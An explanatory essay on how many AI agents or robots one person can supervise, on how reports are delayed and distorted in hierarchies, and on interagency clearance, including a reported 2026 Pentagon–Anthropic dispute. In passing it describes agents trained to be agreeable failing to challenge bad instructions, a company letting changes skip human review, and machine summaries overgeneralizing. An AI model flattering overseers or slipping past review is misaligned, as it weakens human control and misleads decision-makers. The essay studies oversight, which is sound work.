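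In a 2021 field test, one commander directed a mixed swarm of flying and ground robots at an army training site. The test was the final exercise of OFFSET, a programme run by the US military's research agency, DARPA, to develop swarms of small robots for fighting in cities. Julie Adams, Joshua Hamell and Phillip Walker analysed the commander's workload in *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* and concluded that a single human can. The commander's estimated workload often exceeded the overload threshold, but the commander still completed the missions.

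The commander could supervise a hundred robots, far more than eleven, mainly by assigning missions to groups and letting software work out what each robot should do. If one order covers 20 robots, a swarm of 100 needs about as much instruction as five single robots. This was one team's exercise with a trained commander, so it shows that supervision on this scale is possible but gives little idea of how an ordinary operator would manage over a full working day. Work that frequently overloads the operator is also a poor basis for permanent staffing.

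### Teams of AI agents

There is much less evidence about AI agents that do office work. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind wrote in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (February 2026) that it was crucial to establish how many agents a human expert can reliably oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. They expect the number to vary with the goal, the field and the stakes, and would accept looser oversight for routine tasks whose effects are easy to reverse. A ratio of agents to employees, such as a supplier might advertise, counts the agents in use but doesn't measure how well anyone supervises them.

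The closest measurements come from the software company described earlier, which kept up with its larger output by letting more changes skip human review. If supervisors of agents do the same, the number of agents someone appears to manage can keep growing long after careful supervision has stopped. Measuring how many agents one person can supervise would require assigning people different numbers of agents at random and counting the mistakes they miss, which the researchers at the company didn't do.

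Tomašev and colleagues also point to a problem for management by exception. In aviation and medicine, junior staff sometimes fail to challenge a senior person's bad instruction, and an AI agent trained to be agreeable may do the same. They want agents to recognize ambiguous requests and ask a person about them. This is good advice, but every question takes the supervisor's time. In the formula above, if agents ask about 4 percent of their cases instead of 2 percent, one person can supervise only half as many agents.

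Korok Ray, an economist at Texas A&M University, offers a theory of the best team size. Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, supposes that the owner of a system can't see what each agent does and has to reward the agents according to a noisy measure of their combined output. The agents cost something to run, respond to rewards and dislike uncertain ones. In one version of the model, the variance of the noise is A × n^γ × σ², where n is the number of agents and σ reflects how hard performance is to measure. The best team size is then

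n* = [K / ((γ − 1) × σ²)]^(1/γ),

where K is a constant that is smaller when effort is more costly, when the agents dislike risk more or when A is larger.

If γ is 2, doubling σ halves the best team size. So an agency should use smaller teams where the agents' performance is hard to judge. Ray also finds that changing the team's size is a better response to uncertainty than changing the agents' rewards. When he adds a supervisor whose monitoring reduces the noise, the supervisor has to monitor more as the team grows if its own reward stays the same.

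The model limits team size only if γ is greater than 1, meaning that noise grows faster than the team. Ray assumes this because larger teams are harder to coordinate and assess. If the errors in measuring each agent were independent, their variances would add up and γ would be 1. The formula would then give no finite limit, and adding agents would always help, though by less and less. Graicunas made a similar exception for subordinates whose work doesn't interact. The model is also purely theoretical and assumes identical agents that work for rewards. A forecasting tool that gets no reward and runs only on request fits it poorly, although the point about measurement could still hold.

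### Where advisory tools differ from robots

An operator can leave a robot alone only until it stops or gets lost, but a forecasting tool keeps producing forecasts without attention. If a tool takes half an hour to set up and then runs unaided for 30 days, the fan-out formula, applied literally, gives a limit of 1,441 tools per person. One person could keep that many tools running but could not read what they produced.

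For advisory tools, the time their outputs take to check is a better measure than the number of tools. If ten tools each send an official one report a day, and each report takes 48 minutes to read and check, reviewing them fills an eight-hour day. An eleventh tool's report will wait in a backlog, or the official will approve it unread, unless the agency gives some of the checking to other people or AI systems.

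A delay usually matters less for a planning report than for an aircraft, so in this respect the robot experiments may make supervision look harder than it would be in most ministries.

An AI tool's mistakes are harder to see than a robot's. A robot stuck against a wall shows up on the operator's map as a dot that has stopped moving, while a bad forecast looks the same as a good one. Operators in Cummings and Mitchell's simulation were slow to notice vehicles that needed help, but an official might not notice a faulty tool for months.

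The variety of the work also affects how many tools one person can supervise. Cummings and Mitchell simulated aircraft that were all alike and worked independently, and the swarm commander could give one order to a whole group. Similarly, an official who supervises ten copies of a tax-fraud tool can correct all ten with one instruction. An official whose ten tools cover harvests, translation, tax fraud and seven other subjects has to learn enough about each subject to recognize a bad answer, and recall it each time the subject changes. That job is more like running Simon's health department, with its nurses, inspectors and clinics, than commanding a swarm.

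## What is delayed and lost on the way up a hierarchy

When the officials who supervise tools have managers of their own, a tool's report must pass through several levels to reach anyone responsible for the whole organization. At each level, someone needs time to read it and leaves something out when passing it on.

### How long it takes to combine 1,000 reports

In *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (1993), the American economist Roy Radner worked out the shortest possible delay in a simplified organization. He treated managers like computer processors of limited capacity that together combine n items, for example by adding up 1,000 figures. In one step, a processor can read one figure and add it to a running total. Sending a total to another processor takes no time, but the recipient needs a step to read it.

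*Resource Allocation to Information Processing in a Firm* (Baniak and Cukrowski, 2010) gives an example in which 8 managers add up 40 figures. Each manager adds five figures, which takes five steps. Four managers then pass their totals to the other four, who each take one step to add the total they receive to their own. Two of those four pass their new totals to the other two, and then one of the last two reports to the other. The answer is ready after 5 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8 steps, whereas one manager alone would need 40.

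With P processors, the minimum number of steps is

floor(n/P) + ceil(log₂(P + n mod P)),

where "floor" rounds down, "ceil" rounds up, and n mod P is the remainder after dividing n by P. The first term is the time during which everyone reads an equal share. After that there are P running totals, plus any figures left over from the division. Each further step can at best halve the number of figures remaining, because they combine in pairs, and the logarithm counts the halvings.

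The formula gives these delays for 1,000 figures. The last column shows the number of readings needed, n + P − 1, as a share of the number the staff could have done in that time.

| Processors | Steps | Staff time in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 10 | 104 | 97% |
| 100 | 17 | 65% |
| 500 | 11 | 27% |

Going from 10 processors to 100 saves 87 steps, but adding another 400 saves only 6. With 500 processors, merging takes up 9 of the 11 steps, and in the last step one processor works while the other 499 are idle. More than 500 processors would not help, because each needs at least two figures to combine. If each step took 48 minutes in the invented agency, its 100 analysts would take 13.6 hours to combine a day's 1,000 recommendations, and 500 analysts would still take 8.8 hours.

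In the fastest arrangement, everyone reads raw figures, including the person at the top, who also takes reports directly from every level below. This is called skip-level reporting. Garicano and Prat (2011), in *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs*, explain that it uses the time senior people would otherwise spend waiting for reports. Radner admitted that companies rarely work this way.

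More conventional structures are slower. *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I* (Schulte and Grüner, 2003) gives formulas for two of them. In a regular pyramid, where each manager above the bottom level has two subordinates, seven managers need 14 steps for the 40 figures. A flat office with 500 people under one boss needs 502 steps for 1,000 figures, because the boss has to read 500 totals one by one. Cutting layers doesn't always make an organization faster, because someone still has to do the combining those layers did.

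Delay also makes information out of date. *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem* (Van Zandt, 1994) describes a central office that divides resources among shops whose needs keep changing. By its formulas, an office that handles all 1,024 shops itself uses data 14 periods old. If 32 divisions each handle 32 shops, the divisions use data only 9 periods old, but the centre divides resources among them using data 18 periods old. Delegation can thus improve local decisions while leaving the leader with older information. *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* (Van Zandt and Radner, 1999) lists this crowding out of recent information among the disadvantages of size.

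### Information that can't be added up

Radner's result depends on the operation being associative, meaning that the grouping of the inputs doesn't change the answer, so (A*B)*C = A*(B*C). Addition is associative, so a national total is the same whether clerks add up the towns first or the regions first. Cukrowski (1995), in *The Hierarchical Organization of Management in the Firm*, notes that finding the largest number or picking the best project can work this way too.

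Plenty of official information can't be combined accurately from summaries. For example, nobody can calculate a country's median income from the regional medians alone. Warnings can be even harder to combine. Suppose one regional office learns that a port will close for repairs, and another learns that the country's emergency grain is due there the same week. Neither fact is alarming by itself, so each office may leave its fact out of its summary, and then nobody will see the two together.

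Picking the best project is also no longer a simple operation if managers disagree about what "best" means or make random mistakes, because the winner can then depend on who compared which projects. Cukrowski concludes that skip-level reporting is then not always the most efficient structure, and that the best structure has to be worked out separately for each decision problem. A ministry weighing schools against hospitals faces a problem much more like this one than like adding up figures.

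### Specialists who have to explain themselves

People also divide work because they absorb familiar material faster. *The Firm as a Communication Network* (Bolton and Dewatripont, 1994) weighs this gain against the time colleagues need to take in each other's messages.

Suppose every case comes with a legal file and an engineering file. A generalist takes 60 minutes to absorb each file, or 120 minutes per case. A specialist takes 40 minutes per file, so two specialists spend 80 minutes on a case, but one of them also has to read a note from the other. Splitting the work therefore saves time only if the note takes less than 40 minutes to read.

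Bolton and Dewatripont find that efficient networks are centralized and that people delegate only when overloaded. Garicano and Prat explain that Bolton and Dewatripont's model concerns a steady stream of new data, while Radner's structure gives the fastest answer to a single problem. A benefits office's work is more like the steady stream and a crisis team's is more like the single problem, so one ministry may need both structures.

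The theory doesn't predict whether an agency with good AI tools will end up with more specialists or fewer. If a tool cut the time needed to read the specialists' notes from 45 minutes to 10, specializing would become worthwhile. But if it also let a generalist absorb any file in 40 minutes, there would be no reason to split the case.

A shared vocabulary saves specialists time, but it can lose information even when everyone uses it correctly. Garicano and Prat describe a model in which the best vocabulary has precise words for common problems and vague words for rare ones. In a version with two words, where problems range steadily from very rare to common, the best vocabulary uses one word for the rarer 61 percent of the range and the other for the remaining 39 percent. This saves time on an ordinary day, but a minister who reads a report of "other irregularities" learns very little about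 a problem the ministry has never seen before.

### How losses multiply

Williamson (1967) argued in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* that *control loss* limits how large firms can grow. Control loss is the share of a leader's intention, or of a report's content, that is lost as it passes through the layers of a hierarchy. If 90 percent survives each transmission, 59 percent (0.9⁵) survives five.

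Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, explains that Williamson took the loss at each layer as given, citing psychology experiments in which people passed a message along a chain. Information disappeared even though each person believed they had passed on everything important. Economists have since tried to derive the size of the loss from people's incentives, but Mookherjee judged that they had not fully succeeded by 2009.

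In this model, control loss limits how large an organization is worth having, but not how much a larger one could produce. If every manager has five subordinates and each extra layer cuts output per worker by a tenth, each layer multiplies the number of front-line workers by 5 and their total output by 5 × 0.9 = 4.5. A firm should stop growing when the extra output no longer covers the extra wages.

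The figure of 59 percent can mislead, because a summary is meant to leave things out. A good one-page summary of a 1,000-page file drops nearly all of its words and may lose nothing that matters. The important quantity is the share of facts that would have changed the leader's decision, and Williamson's model offers no way to measure that in a ministry.

More layers can even reduce mistakes. Schulte and Grüner study managers who look for the best of many options by comparing two at a time and who sometimes discard the better one. Suppose there are 1,024 options and each comparison is right 95 percent of the time. By their formulas, a manager working alone has about a 2 percent chance of ending up with the best option, because an option considered early has to win hundreds of comparisons. With 512 managers in Radner's arrangement, the best option has to win only ten, so its chance of being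 chosen is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. The risk of losing a piece of information therefore depends on how many error-prone steps it goes through, and a hierarchy can reduce that number as well as increase it.

### Telling superiors what they want to hear

Information is also lost when officials deliberately shape reports to suit themselves, a problem studied by Gordon Tullock in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965) and Anthony Downs in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967). In Tullock's account, officials want promotion, which depends on pleasing a superior. Downs expected officials to exaggerate news that makes them look good and play down news that doesn't.

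Deliberate distortion adds up faster than honest error because the errors mostly go in the same direction. If five levels each raise a figure by 10 percent, the final figure will be 61 percent too high. If each level instead made an independent random error of about 10 percent, the errors would partly cancel, and the final figure would typically be off by about 22 percent.

In 1958, during Mao Zedong's campaign for rapid growth, the Great Leap Forward, local officials in China competed to report record grain crops to superiors who demanded them. The government announced a harvest of 375 million tonnes, cut the figure to 250 million the next year and later settled on about 200 million. Five levels of officials between the village and Beijing could have produced the original figure by adding only 13 percent each, though the exaggeration was surely spread less evenly. The state then took about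 40 percent of the 1959 harvest, up from 29 percent the year before, although the harvest was smaller. When villages couldn't deliver, officials searched them for hidden grain. False reports were one of several causes of the famine that followed, which killed tens of millions of people by most estimates.

Officials in democracies distort reports too. In 1967 the US military command in Vietnam put enemy strength at about 300,000. Sam Adams, a CIA analyst who worked from captured documents, thought the true number could be close to twice that, largely because he counted far more part-time militia. Harold Ford describes the dispute in *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers* (1998), a history published by the CIA. The command reasonably argued that such militia were not really soldiers, but its deputy commander, General Creighton Abrams, also warned in a cable that the press would draw gloomy conclusions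 from a higher total. The estimate agreed on that November, two months before the enemy's Tet Offensive, left the militia out of the military total.

Adams lost the argument, but he had his own evidence and worked for a different agency, so Washington at least heard the higher number. Downs recommended this kind of overlap, along with contacts that bypass the middle levels. If two chains each have a 59 percent chance of delivering a fact, the chance that at least one delivers it is 83 percent. This assumes the chains lose facts independently, but two offices that fear the same minister may well leave out the same facts.

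### Who has to approve

A hierarchy also sends proposals upward for approval. Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz's *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), which Garicano and Prat summarize, compares two ways of arranging the reviewers. If each reviewer approves a proposal with probability s, two reviewers in series, who must both approve it, pass it with probability s². Two in parallel, either of whom can approve it, pass it with probability 2s − s².

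Suppose a reviewer passes 80 percent of good proposals and 30 percent of bad ones.

| Arrangement | Good proposals passed | Bad proposals passed |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 30% |
| Two in series | 64% | 9% |
| Two in parallel | 96% | 51% |
| Five in series | 33% | 0.2% |

Requiring five successive approvals stops almost every bad proposal, but also two thirds of the good ones. Garicano and Prat use this effect to explain why established firms with reputations to protect produce few new ideas. If other agencies can also refuse a proposal, it needs even more approvals.

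Whether reviewers should work in series or in parallel depends on how many proposals are good and how much harm a bad one does. Suppose 950 of a tool's 1,000 recommendations are sound. Two reviewers in series would pass 608 sound recommendations and about 4 or 5 bad ones, while two in parallel would pass 912 and about 25. Parallel review therefore passes 304 more sound recommendations and about 21 more bad ones, which makes it the better choice unless a bad one does more than about 14 times as much harm as a sound one does good. That could easily be true of air strikes but is unlikely for routine bridge inspections. An agency that gets a very reliable tool and keeps its old chain of signatures may therefore lose much of the benefit.

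These figures apply only if reviewers judge independently. In a real chain, the second reviewer knows the first has approved and may simply trust that decision. If so, the second review catches nothing more, and 30 percent of bad proposals get through.

Better reviewers make the arrangement less important. If AI help let each reviewer pass 95 percent of good proposals and only 5 percent of bad ones, two in series would pass 90 percent of the good and 0.25 percent of the bad. The experiments on people using AI advice suggest that agencies shouldn't count on such a large improvement.

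### Warnings that arrive and change nothing

In July 1959 China's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to Mao about the exaggerated reports and the failures of the Great Leap. The information reached the top of the hierarchy largely intact, but Mao treated the letter as an attack, dismissed Peng and renewed the campaign.

In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the American political scientist Richard Betts examined famous surprises and argued that the leaders who receive intelligence analysis make the worst mistakes most often, analysts make them sometimes, and the people who collect the information seldom do. "Intelligence failure is political and psychological more often than organizational," he wrote. Leaders interpret reports in light of policies they already hold, and their workload leaves little time to reconsider those policies. Evidence before an attack is also usually ambiguous,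 so a leader can find an innocent explanation for it.

Betts doubted that reorganization could solve this, because most remedies create problems of their own. For example, a more sensitive warning system produces more false alarms, and leaders learn to ignore it. Israel mobilized at considerable expense in May 1973, when Egypt seemed to be preparing for war, and no attack came. In October the signs returned, but Israel ordered full mobilization only on the morning of the attack. Israel's leaders shared the blame with their intelligence chief, who had told them that war was unlikely.

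Famous surprise attacks are a biased sample, because when a leader acts on a warning, the attack may never happen and historians have little to study. Betts's cases show that delivering a good warning isn't enough to make leaders act, but not how often they ignore one.

Some warnings are missed because they arrive at a bad time. Jonaityte and Warglien describe the "garbage can" model of decisions, in which people can attend to only one choice at a time and problems move between meetings without being tied to a particular choice. In the model, many decisions are made before anyone connects them to the relevant problem. A minister busy with a budget vote may leave a correct flood warning unread, even if they have no prior view about floods.

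### What machine summaries can recover

A tool that can read all 1,000 reports needs no chain of people to merge them, which removes most of Radner's delay. It can also detect that the grain is heading for the closed port, which separate summarizers might miss, however many there are. This is probably the most valuable improvement, but it requires access to both offices' records.

Losses from honest summarizing should shrink as well. If five successive rewrites each keep 90 percent of the important facts, the leader gets about 59 percent of them. Replacing the five with a single summary that keeps 90 percent would give the leader all of that 90 percent. The leader can also ask follow-up questions or open the original report. But if each department's tool summarizes the previous department's summary, the losses compound again. Five summaries would each have to keep about 98 percent of the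 facts to match one that keeps 90 percent.

Machine summaries can introduce errors of their own, such as turning limited findings into broader claims. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee, 2025) compared nearly 5,000 machine summaries with the original scientific texts. Many overgeneralized in this way, and the odds of their doing so were almost five times as high as for summaries by people. Newer models may do better than the ones tested, but leaving "in some districts" out of a report to a minister could matter a great deal. If every department uses the same tool, they may all lose the same qualification.

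Deliberate distortion is harder to remove. A tool that had read only the county reports of 1958 would have accurately summarized false harvest figures. Tools help more when they can use evidence that the reporting officials don't control, such as satellite images of the fields. In Vietnam, software could have read far more captured documents than Adams did, but the dispute was also about whether to count part-time militiamen as soldiers, and whoever chooses a tool's categories can still shape the total.

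A tool can warn a leader within minutes and explain the warning as often as necessary, but a leader who dislikes one summary can ask for another with a different emphasis. A tool might do better than a subordinate in one respect, because it has no career to protect. But people still choose what it reads, write its instructions and decide whether to forward its reports, and in China in 1959 those people would have had good reason to fear being punished as Peng was.

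## Agreement between agencies with separate powers

If the office that knows about the port closure is in the transport ministry and the office that knows about the emergency grain is in the agriculture ministry, no manager below the head of government can order both to open their records to a tool. Acting on the warning raises the same problem, because one ministry controls the port and the other controls the grain.

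A *clearance point* is a step at which a separate office must agree before an action can go ahead. Some clearance points come from the law. For example, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) may give tax records to another agency only where Congress has made an exception. Others come from budgets, since money voted for one purpose usually can't pay for another. An agency that collects secret material can often forbid recipients to pass it on. Officials may also classify a collection of facts that were harmless separately, which makes it harder to use a tool whose main purpose is combining facts. Agencies' goals can also conflict, as when police want to arrest a suspect but an intelligence service would rather keep listening to his calls.

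### Bargaining and turf

Najam (1995) wrote in *Learning from the Literature on Policy Implementation* that the state is "never a unitary actor" at the domestic level. By the time a policy reaches a particular town, he argued, the state has become many organizations with different and often conflicting interests.

Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971), a book on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, gives the standard account of how officials bargain over government decisions. In its bureaucratic-politics model, each official sees part of the problem and holds views that depend heavily on their post. The government's actions result from bargaining among these officials and may be something none of them wanted.

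One of his examples concerns a surveillance tool, the U-2 spy plane. In early October 1962 officials agreed that a U-2 should photograph western Cuba, where reports suggested that the Soviet Union was installing missiles. The CIA and the Air Force both wanted the photographs, but they disagreed about who should fly the plane. The CIA had been flying these missions and wanted to continue. The Air Force argued that if Cuba might shoot the plane down, the pilot should be in uniform. The Air Force won, and its pilots then had to learn to fly the CIA's version of the aircraft. The flight that found the missiles took place on 14 October, about ten days after the decision, although bad weather caused part of the delay.

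Stephen Krasner, another political scientist, objected in 1972 that presidents choose their senior officials and can overrule them, so blaming the bureaucracy excuses the person in charge. His objection is fair for a crisis that had the president's full attention, but on most days a president can settle only a few such disputes and leaves the rest to the agencies.

James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that agencies resist working together, even when it would bring them money, because they value autonomy, often more than growth. By autonomy he meant control over a distinct task without rivals. J. Edgar Hoover, for example, long kept the FBI out of drug enforcement, which would have brought more staff but also a risk of corruption. Wilson's advice to executives on protecting their autonomy includes fighting organizations that want to take over their tasks and being wary of joint ventures.

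By this logic, an agency that lends a tool or its data has to spend staff time on the loan and takes some of the blame for any misuse, while the borrower gets most of the credit for any success. A superhuman tool could make an agency more protective, because the agency is harder to replace if no other office has the tool.

### Seventy agreements in Oakland

In 1966 the Economic Development Administration, a US federal agency, announced about $23 million of projects in Oakland, California, to create some 3,000 jobs, mainly for unemployed Black residents. Several years later it had spent only a small part of the money and created few jobs. In *Implementation*, first published in 1973, Pressman and Wildavsky (1984) tried to explain why a programme with money and hardly any opponents had achieved so little.

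Pressman and Wildavsky's *Implementation* counted 30 decision points in a federal jobs programme in Oakland, which together required 70 separate agreements. If a programme needs all n agreements, and each has an independent probability p of being reached, its chance of success is pⁿ.

| Chance of each agreement | 12 agreements needed | 70 agreements needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7% | about 1 in 6 million |
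| 90% | 28% | 0.06% |
| 95% | 54% | 3% |
| 99% | 89% | 49% |

Taken literally, the table implies that complicated programmes should rarely succeed, yet many do. Elinor Bowen replied in 1982 that the formula leaves out much of what people do to get agreement. One office's approval makes the next office's more likely. Supporters can also combine several requests into one package, ask again after a refusal, or drop the parts of a plan that need the most approvals.

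The effect of these changes is large. The figures below start from 70 agreements at 95 percent each, with numbers chosen for illustration.

| What changes | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3% |
| After the first 10 approvals, each of the other 60 has a 99.5% chance | 44% |
| Supporters combine the 70 requests into 12 packages, each with a 95% chance | 54% |
| Supporters can ask each of the 70 offices a second time | 84% |
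| Supporters use 12 packages and can ask twice for each | 97% |

The retry figures assume that an office that has refused once is as likely as any other to agree the next time. That may be true if the office refused because it was busy, but an office that believes the plan is illegal will probably refuse again.

*Improbable Implementation* (Alexander, 1989) tested the original model and concluded that its result depended on its assumptions and computations. It also concluded that no empirical evidence supported the model's range of probabilities, and that the model fitted only one special case of how governments carry out policy. It added that programmes may need organizations to depend on one another to succeed. The model's 3 percent result is therefore not an estimate of how often agencies fail to agree.

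The arithmetic also treats every failure to agree as final. In Oakland the usual trouble was that people who supported the programme had other things to do first. Even if all 70 offices were certain to approve, at three weeks each, one after another, they would take 210 weeks, or about four years. A superhuman tool that designed the programme in an afternoon would hardly change that total. The tool could shorten each three-week wait by drafting the office's paperwork and answering its questions, provided the office was slow because of the work and didn't object to the plan.

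### What agencies knew before 11 September 2001

*The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004) describes the best-known failure to combine information. In January 2000 the CIA followed Khalid al-Mihdhar to a gathering of suspected al-Qaeda members in Malaysia and learned that he had a US visa. In March it learned that his companion Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. The CIA didn't get the two men onto the government's watchlist until late August 2001. Both were on the plane that hit the Pentagon on 11 September.

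Other offices had other relevant information. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix warned that Osama bin Laden might be sending followers to American flight schools. In August the authorities in Minnesota detained Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student whose instructors found him suspicious. The CIA's director received a briefing about him titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but considered it the FBI's case and didn't raise it with the FBI or the White House.

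Secrecy rules got in the way too, partly because officials misunderstood them. Under restrictions known as "the wall", the FBI kept some intelligence away from criminal investigators. When the bureau finally began to look for Mihdhar, an analyst told an experienced criminal investigator in New York that he couldn't take part. The Commission found that everyone involved was confused about the rules and that the investigator could legally have joined the search.

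The Commission listed ten missed opportunities but did not claim that taking any one of them would have stopped the plot. The clues also stand out more now than they did among the many other warnings of that summer. Even then, software could easily have matched a suspect's name against visa and flight records. But it would have needed access to several agencies' files, and the officials who misread the rules could just as easily have refused it that access.

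Congress responded in 2004 by creating a Director of National Intelligence to oversee the separate intelligence agencies. It also gave a legal basis to the National Counterterrorism Center, where staff from many agencies use one another's databases. The director's authority over budgets and staff is limited, and the Defense Department kept control of several of the largest agencies.

Evaluations of the reforms are mixed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, added the sharing of terrorism information to its list of high-risk problems in 2005 and removed it in 2017 after finding enough progress. In 2012, a Senate subcommittee was much more critical of "fusion centers", the state and local offices set up to share such information. It examined 610 draft reports written over 13 months, nearly a third of which reviewers in Washington had cancelled,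 and found many shoddy or late.

The attempted bombing of an airliner on Christmas Day 2009 tested the new arrangements. The bomber's father had warned the US embassy in Nigeria about him five weeks earlier, and the government also had intelligence about a plot in Yemen. The bomber still boarded a flight to Detroit, but his explosives failed to go off properly. The White House's review concluded that analysts already had access to most of the relevant information but hadn't put it together. A Senate committee identified 14 failures and faulted the organization of the new centre. Because the reforms had improved access to information, a tool that reads everything could help much more with piecing it together than it could have in 2001.

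Wider access also made a large leak possible. After 2001, the State Department put its diplomatic cables on a network that many military staff could use. In 2010, Chelsea Manning, a junior army analyst in Iraq, gave more than 250,000 cables to WikiLeaks, and the department then disconnected them from the network.

### Sharing AI systems and data since 2025

In July 2025 GAO reported that 11 federal agencies had increased their listed uses of generative AI from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. Most of the agencies it interviewed described existing federal rules, such as those on data privacy, as a possible obstacle. Interviews can't establish how much the rules slow agencies down, but a ninefold increase in a year suggests that they don't stop agencies from adopting AI internally. Agencies seem to find it harder to share what they learn. In January 2026 GAO found that large buyers of AI, including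 the Defense Department, weren't systematically collecting lessons from their purchases, so another agency might have to negotiate a similar contract without them.

The White House has tried to remove some barriers by order. In March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on "eliminating information silos", which told agency heads to give designated federal officials access to unclassified records and to share data across agencies. The order couldn't repeal the laws that protect particular records. That April the tax and immigration authorities agreed on a procedure for sharing taxpayers' addresses. Immigration and Customs Enforcement then asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and in August the IRS supplied about 47,000. In November a federal judge ruled that the IRS had broken the law, because it hadn't made sure that the requests met the statute's conditions. (In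 a separate case, another judge had declined to block the agreement itself.)

The agencies took months to negotiate the transfer, but matching the names was quick. Whether the legal conditions were an obstacle or a protection depends on one's view of the transfer's purpose. They exist partly so that people will report their income without fearing how other agencies might use the information. If data-sharing makes people stop filing tax returns, the tax agency collects less revenue, so it has a reason to refuse that is unrelated to guarding its authority.

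### When a company owns the tool

A government that rents its tools may also need the owner's agreement. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four American AI companies, including Anthropic. According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, national security agencies reportedly used Anthropic's Claude models for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

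The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic asked to exclude fully autonomous weapons, arguing that current models aren't reliable enough, and mass surveillance of Americans, arguing that it violates fundamental rights. After talks failed, President Trump told federal agencies on 27 February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would have the company designated a supply chain risk. The government can use such a designation to bar its contractors from using a company's products in their government work. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, relying on two separate laws.

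In August a judge in California struck down the designation under one law, but on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other by two votes to one. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the California judge found no meaningful threat to national security and called the Pentagon's action "unlawful retaliation". *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a summary by the law firm Steptoe, explains that the appeals court majority asked only whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable. The government had shown that Claude refused some researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The government feared that a refusal during an operation could get people killed.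 The majority held that such a risk was enough even without hostile intent, while the dissenting judge thought the law required malice.

Some of that evidence is thin. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after delivery. The worry about dependence is still serious. A commander who plans around a tool needs to know beforehand what it won't do, and a supplier that trains each new version has some influence over that.

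Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considered a rehearing likely. The designation was still in force at that time.

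On 20 November the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk and that the appeals court had "confirmed" it. The court had decided only that Hegseth's view was reasonable, and didn't independently assess the danger. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost on a partisan site, quotes Michael as saying that the company forbids battlefield management and weapons development. Anthropic says it asked for two exceptions, which are much narrower than that. Michael also said the Pentagon doesn't use Claude for "war activities", which leaves open whether it uses Claude for something else.

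At the same time, different government offices treated Anthropic as a supplier, a security risk and the owner of technology that officials wanted to keep from foreigners. According to a CNBC report cited on the same page, the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. In May Michael described the company's Mythos model, which finds software flaws, as a separate national security matter for the whole government. In June the Commerce Department reportedly restricted exports of two Anthropic models and lifted the controls 18 days later.

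A company's refusal is a weaker barrier than an agency's legal power, because the customer can switch to another supplier. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreements with eight other technology companies for its classified systems. If each company had an even chance of refusing a particular use, and they decided independently, all eight would refuse in only one of 256 cases. Their tools may not be equally good, and replacing a model that staff and contractors already rely on takes work. But unless other suppliers insist on the same terms, one supplier's restriction on military AI is more likely to delay the military than to stop it.

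### When the delay is worth it

Requiring separate approvals can stop mistakes as well as good ideas. If a project would bring benefits of $50,000 a day, an office that takes 20 days to approve it costs the public $1 million. If one project in 50 contains an error that would do $100 million of damage, and the office catches half of these errors, its review saves an average of $1 million per project, which equals the cost of the delay.

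Whether offices review a project in turn or at the same time can matter more than how many reviews there are. If five offices each independently catch half the errors, together they catch 97 percent, which saves about $1.9 million per project. Five reviews in turn take 100 days, and the delay costs $5 million, more than the reviews save. Having all five offices review the project during the same 20 days reduces the cost of delay to $1 million, which makes the reviews worthwhile.

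Australia's "Robodebt" scheme is a strong argument for requiring a legal clearance that officials can't avoid. From 2015 the government compared tax records with what welfare recipients had reported. It divided each person's yearly income evenly across fortnights and demanded repayment if the result didn't match the earnings they had declared. This method was wrong for anyone with irregular work. Lawyers at the social services department had advised in 2014 that the law didn't allow it, but the proposal that went to ministers said no change in the law was needed. The government claimed at least A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people before it abandoned the method in 2019. A superhuman tool given the same instruction would have produced the same debts faster than the crude software the government used.

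The lawyers were right and objected in time, but no one was required to act on their objection. American law gives this kind of objection more force. Since 1988, agencies that match their records to decide on benefits have generally had to sign a written agreement, get a review board's approval, and independently verify a match before cutting anyone's payments. These requirements slow all such schemes, including the sound ones.

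Agencies can also treat the rules as a formality. In a court filing of 20 October, 17 former national security officials argued that the Pentagon had done this with Anthropic. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they said the law required Hegseth to identify a specific threat, consider alternatives and document his reasons before deciding. They noted that he announced the result four days before he signed the formal determination. Their brief supports one side, and the appeals court had already accepted the designation. Still, a review that starts after the decision can delay an action without giving anyone a chance to change it.

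By contrast, the wall that kept an investigator out of the search for Mihdhar delayed an urgent job and, in this case, protected no one's rights, since the investigator was legally free to help. A written answer from a lawyer that afternoon might have solved the problem without any reorganization.

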